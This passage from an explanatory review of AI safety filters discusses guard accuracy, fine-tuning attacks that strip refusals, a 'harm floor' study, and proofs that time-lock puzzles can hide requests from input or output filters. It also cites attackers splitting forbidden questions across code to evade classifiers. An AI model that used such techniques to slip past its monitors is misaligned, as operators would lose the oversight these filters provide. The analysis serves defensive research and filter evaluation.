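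The estimate will be too low if the model starts writing unsafe answers that the guard misses. Suppose the true rate stays at 3% but t drops to 30%. The filter now blocks 2.84% of answers, and an operator who still assumes 90% will conclude that the model's unsafe rate has fallen below 1%. Fewer corrections indicate a safer model only if the guard's accuracy has not changed, so operators need to check samples of the answers that passed.

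Ball and Haupt counted blocked answers for the version of their method that rewards clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts. The number rose for every model, from 178 to 417 for the smallest and from 88 to 360 for the 7B Qwen model. They don't report this count for the main version.

### Testing after further fine-tuning

A low unsafe rate with the filter off can still be fragile. Evaluators can test this by fine-tuning the model further and measuring again.

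*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports this test for several ways of preparing pretraining data on medical topics. Attacks that fine-tuned the finished model succeeded 43.2% of the time when the researchers had only removed explicitly unsafe material from the data, and 2.2% of the time when they had added safety reflections to it.

Evaluations should also include models fine-tuned on harmless data. *DataShield* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on Dolly, a dataset of general instructions, after removing the 20% of examples most likely to weaken the model's safety. In one case, attacks on the fine-tuned model still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 12.75% for the original model.

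The length of the test also matters. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained on filtered data, that still resisted acquiring dangerous biological knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material. The Llama-2 model in Qi and colleagues' experiment lost most of its refusals after four weight updates, though regaining a willingness to answer is easier than learning new facts.

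### Which studies report the unfiltered model?

Most studies of filters added after training report a result with the filter off. Studies of safety training usually compare models without any filter. The table shows which of the four results several language-model studies report.

| Study | No added safety training, filter off | No added safety training, filter on | Safety training, filter off | Safety training, filter on |
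|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einbinder and colleagues (value filter) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Aliev and colleagues (HyperSafe) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ball and Haupt (Boundary Guidance) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues (InferenceGuard) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca with and without their filter, both before and after Safe RLHF. But Safe RLHF used a learned cost and no filter, so the comparison does not show what a language model learns from a filter during training. Ball and Haupt trained their models for use with a filter but did not report how those models behave without it. They could fill this gap by scoring the models' answers with Llama Guard switched off.

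Google ran all the safety tests in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) without safety filters, to measure the model's own behaviour. This suits an open-weight model, which people can run without any filter. The report describes policy violations as minimal for every model size.

### The harm floor study

Dutt and colleagues reported that filters reduced harmful answers only up to a point. They tested each filter on indirect cybersecurity requests and unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with a budget of 1, 4, 16 or 64 queries to the model per prompt.

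They compared three main types of filter. The black-box filter generated several answers and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. The second also used the answer's length and signs of confidence. The third used part of its budget to estimate a typical risk score, then accepted an answer that scored below a threshold. The black-box filter did best in all the results below.

| Model | Harmful answers, 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
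|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

With one query, the black-box filter has only one answer to return, so the first column effectively shows the unfiltered model. The rates fell sharply at first and then barely changed. Dutt and colleagues call the remaining rate a harm floor. A stronger filter that combined several checks did not reduce the rate to zero either. In a smaller test, none of the defences tried reduced it to zero for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or three other well-known models.

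Their explanation starts from the earlier point that reweighting probabilities never makes a possible answer impossible. But some filters, such as Einbinder and colleagues' value filter, set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. Dutt and colleagues exclude such hard cut-offs from their definition.

Their claim that any filter with a limited budget leaves some minimum rate of harm is false for filters that can refuse. If such a filter recognises harm perfectly, it can check one answer and refuse if that answer is harmful, which reduces the harmful rate to zero. If its detector is imperfect, the rate is the model's harmful rate multiplied by the share of harmful answers that the detector misses.

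One of their supporting theorems also gives a minimum rate that shrinks towards zero as the number of queries, m, grows, rather than a fixed floor. This minimum is proportional to d/m, where d measures how complicated the set of harmful answers is.

One possible cause of the measured plateau is that the model almost never answers some prompts safely. If only 1% of its answers to a prompt are safe, the chance of getting at least one safe answer is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. A group of such prompts would make the curve look flat even though many more attempts would keep lowering it.

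The way harm was measured may also explain part of the plateau. Dutt and colleagues labelled answers as harmful mainly by looking for words and phrases, such as exploit terms and step-by-step instructions. A safe explanation of how to defend against phishing may contain many of the same words. If the filter and the label had used identical rules, the black-box filter could have failed only when all 64 candidates broke them. If their keyword lists differed, part of the plateau comes from that mismatch.

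Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluation and that their figures are not definitive lower bounds. The study is good evidence that generating more answers does little to help a filter that recognises harm poorly. Because the main experiments did not include filters based on trained guard models, the study does not establish a minimum rate for them.

### When harm is too hard to detect

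Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument for a limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that detection itself can be impossible in practice for some models. Their filter must accept innocent prompts, so it cannot refuse everything. It can query the model during its own training but cannot inspect the model's weights.

The main theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it instead of the model.

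The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver must square a number t times in a row and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The maker knows the two prime numbers whose product is n and can use them to skip most of the steps.

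The construction works in four stages:

1. A source of innocent prompts chooses its words at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens.
2. An attacker replaces those random choices with a puzzle and an encrypted request. Both look random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other from the same source.
3. The model works out the choices from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.
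4. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still separate these prompts from innocent ones, it would have broken the cryptography.

The paper proves related results under other assumptions.

| What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters |
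| Prompts, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
| Answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model |

A one-way function is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

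All of these theorems establish that a model with the required behaviour exists. Ball and colleagues build one that looks for hidden puzzles and acts on what it finds, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They do not show that any model in use does this.

The result about answers also depends on a specially constructed definition of harm. An answer counts as harmful if it hides a certain message in a puzzle, even though any ordinary reader would take far too long to solve it. This is closer to a business plan that looks sensible and turns out to be harmful only when a company carries it out. It doesn't fit a request for dangerous instructions, because the person asking has to be able to read them.

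For these reasons, the theorems do not give the error rate an operator needs, which is how often a particular filter fails with a particular model and its users. They show that for some model and some prompts, every filter of a certain kind must fail. A filter could miss every prompt with a hidden puzzle and still catch 99% of the harmful requests that people actually send.

Operators can also avoid some of the assumptions behind Ball and colleagues' conclusion, which applies to filters without access to the model's internals. For example, the linear probe in the final version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reads the model's activations, so it is not limited to the text.

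They argue that the theorems still deserve attention because attackers have exploited weaknesses that had seemed purely theoretical. In 2016, thieves used one to take more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain.

A milder form of the same imbalance already appears in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that when attackers split a forbidden question across a computer program, the model could reassemble the question but the input classifier could not.
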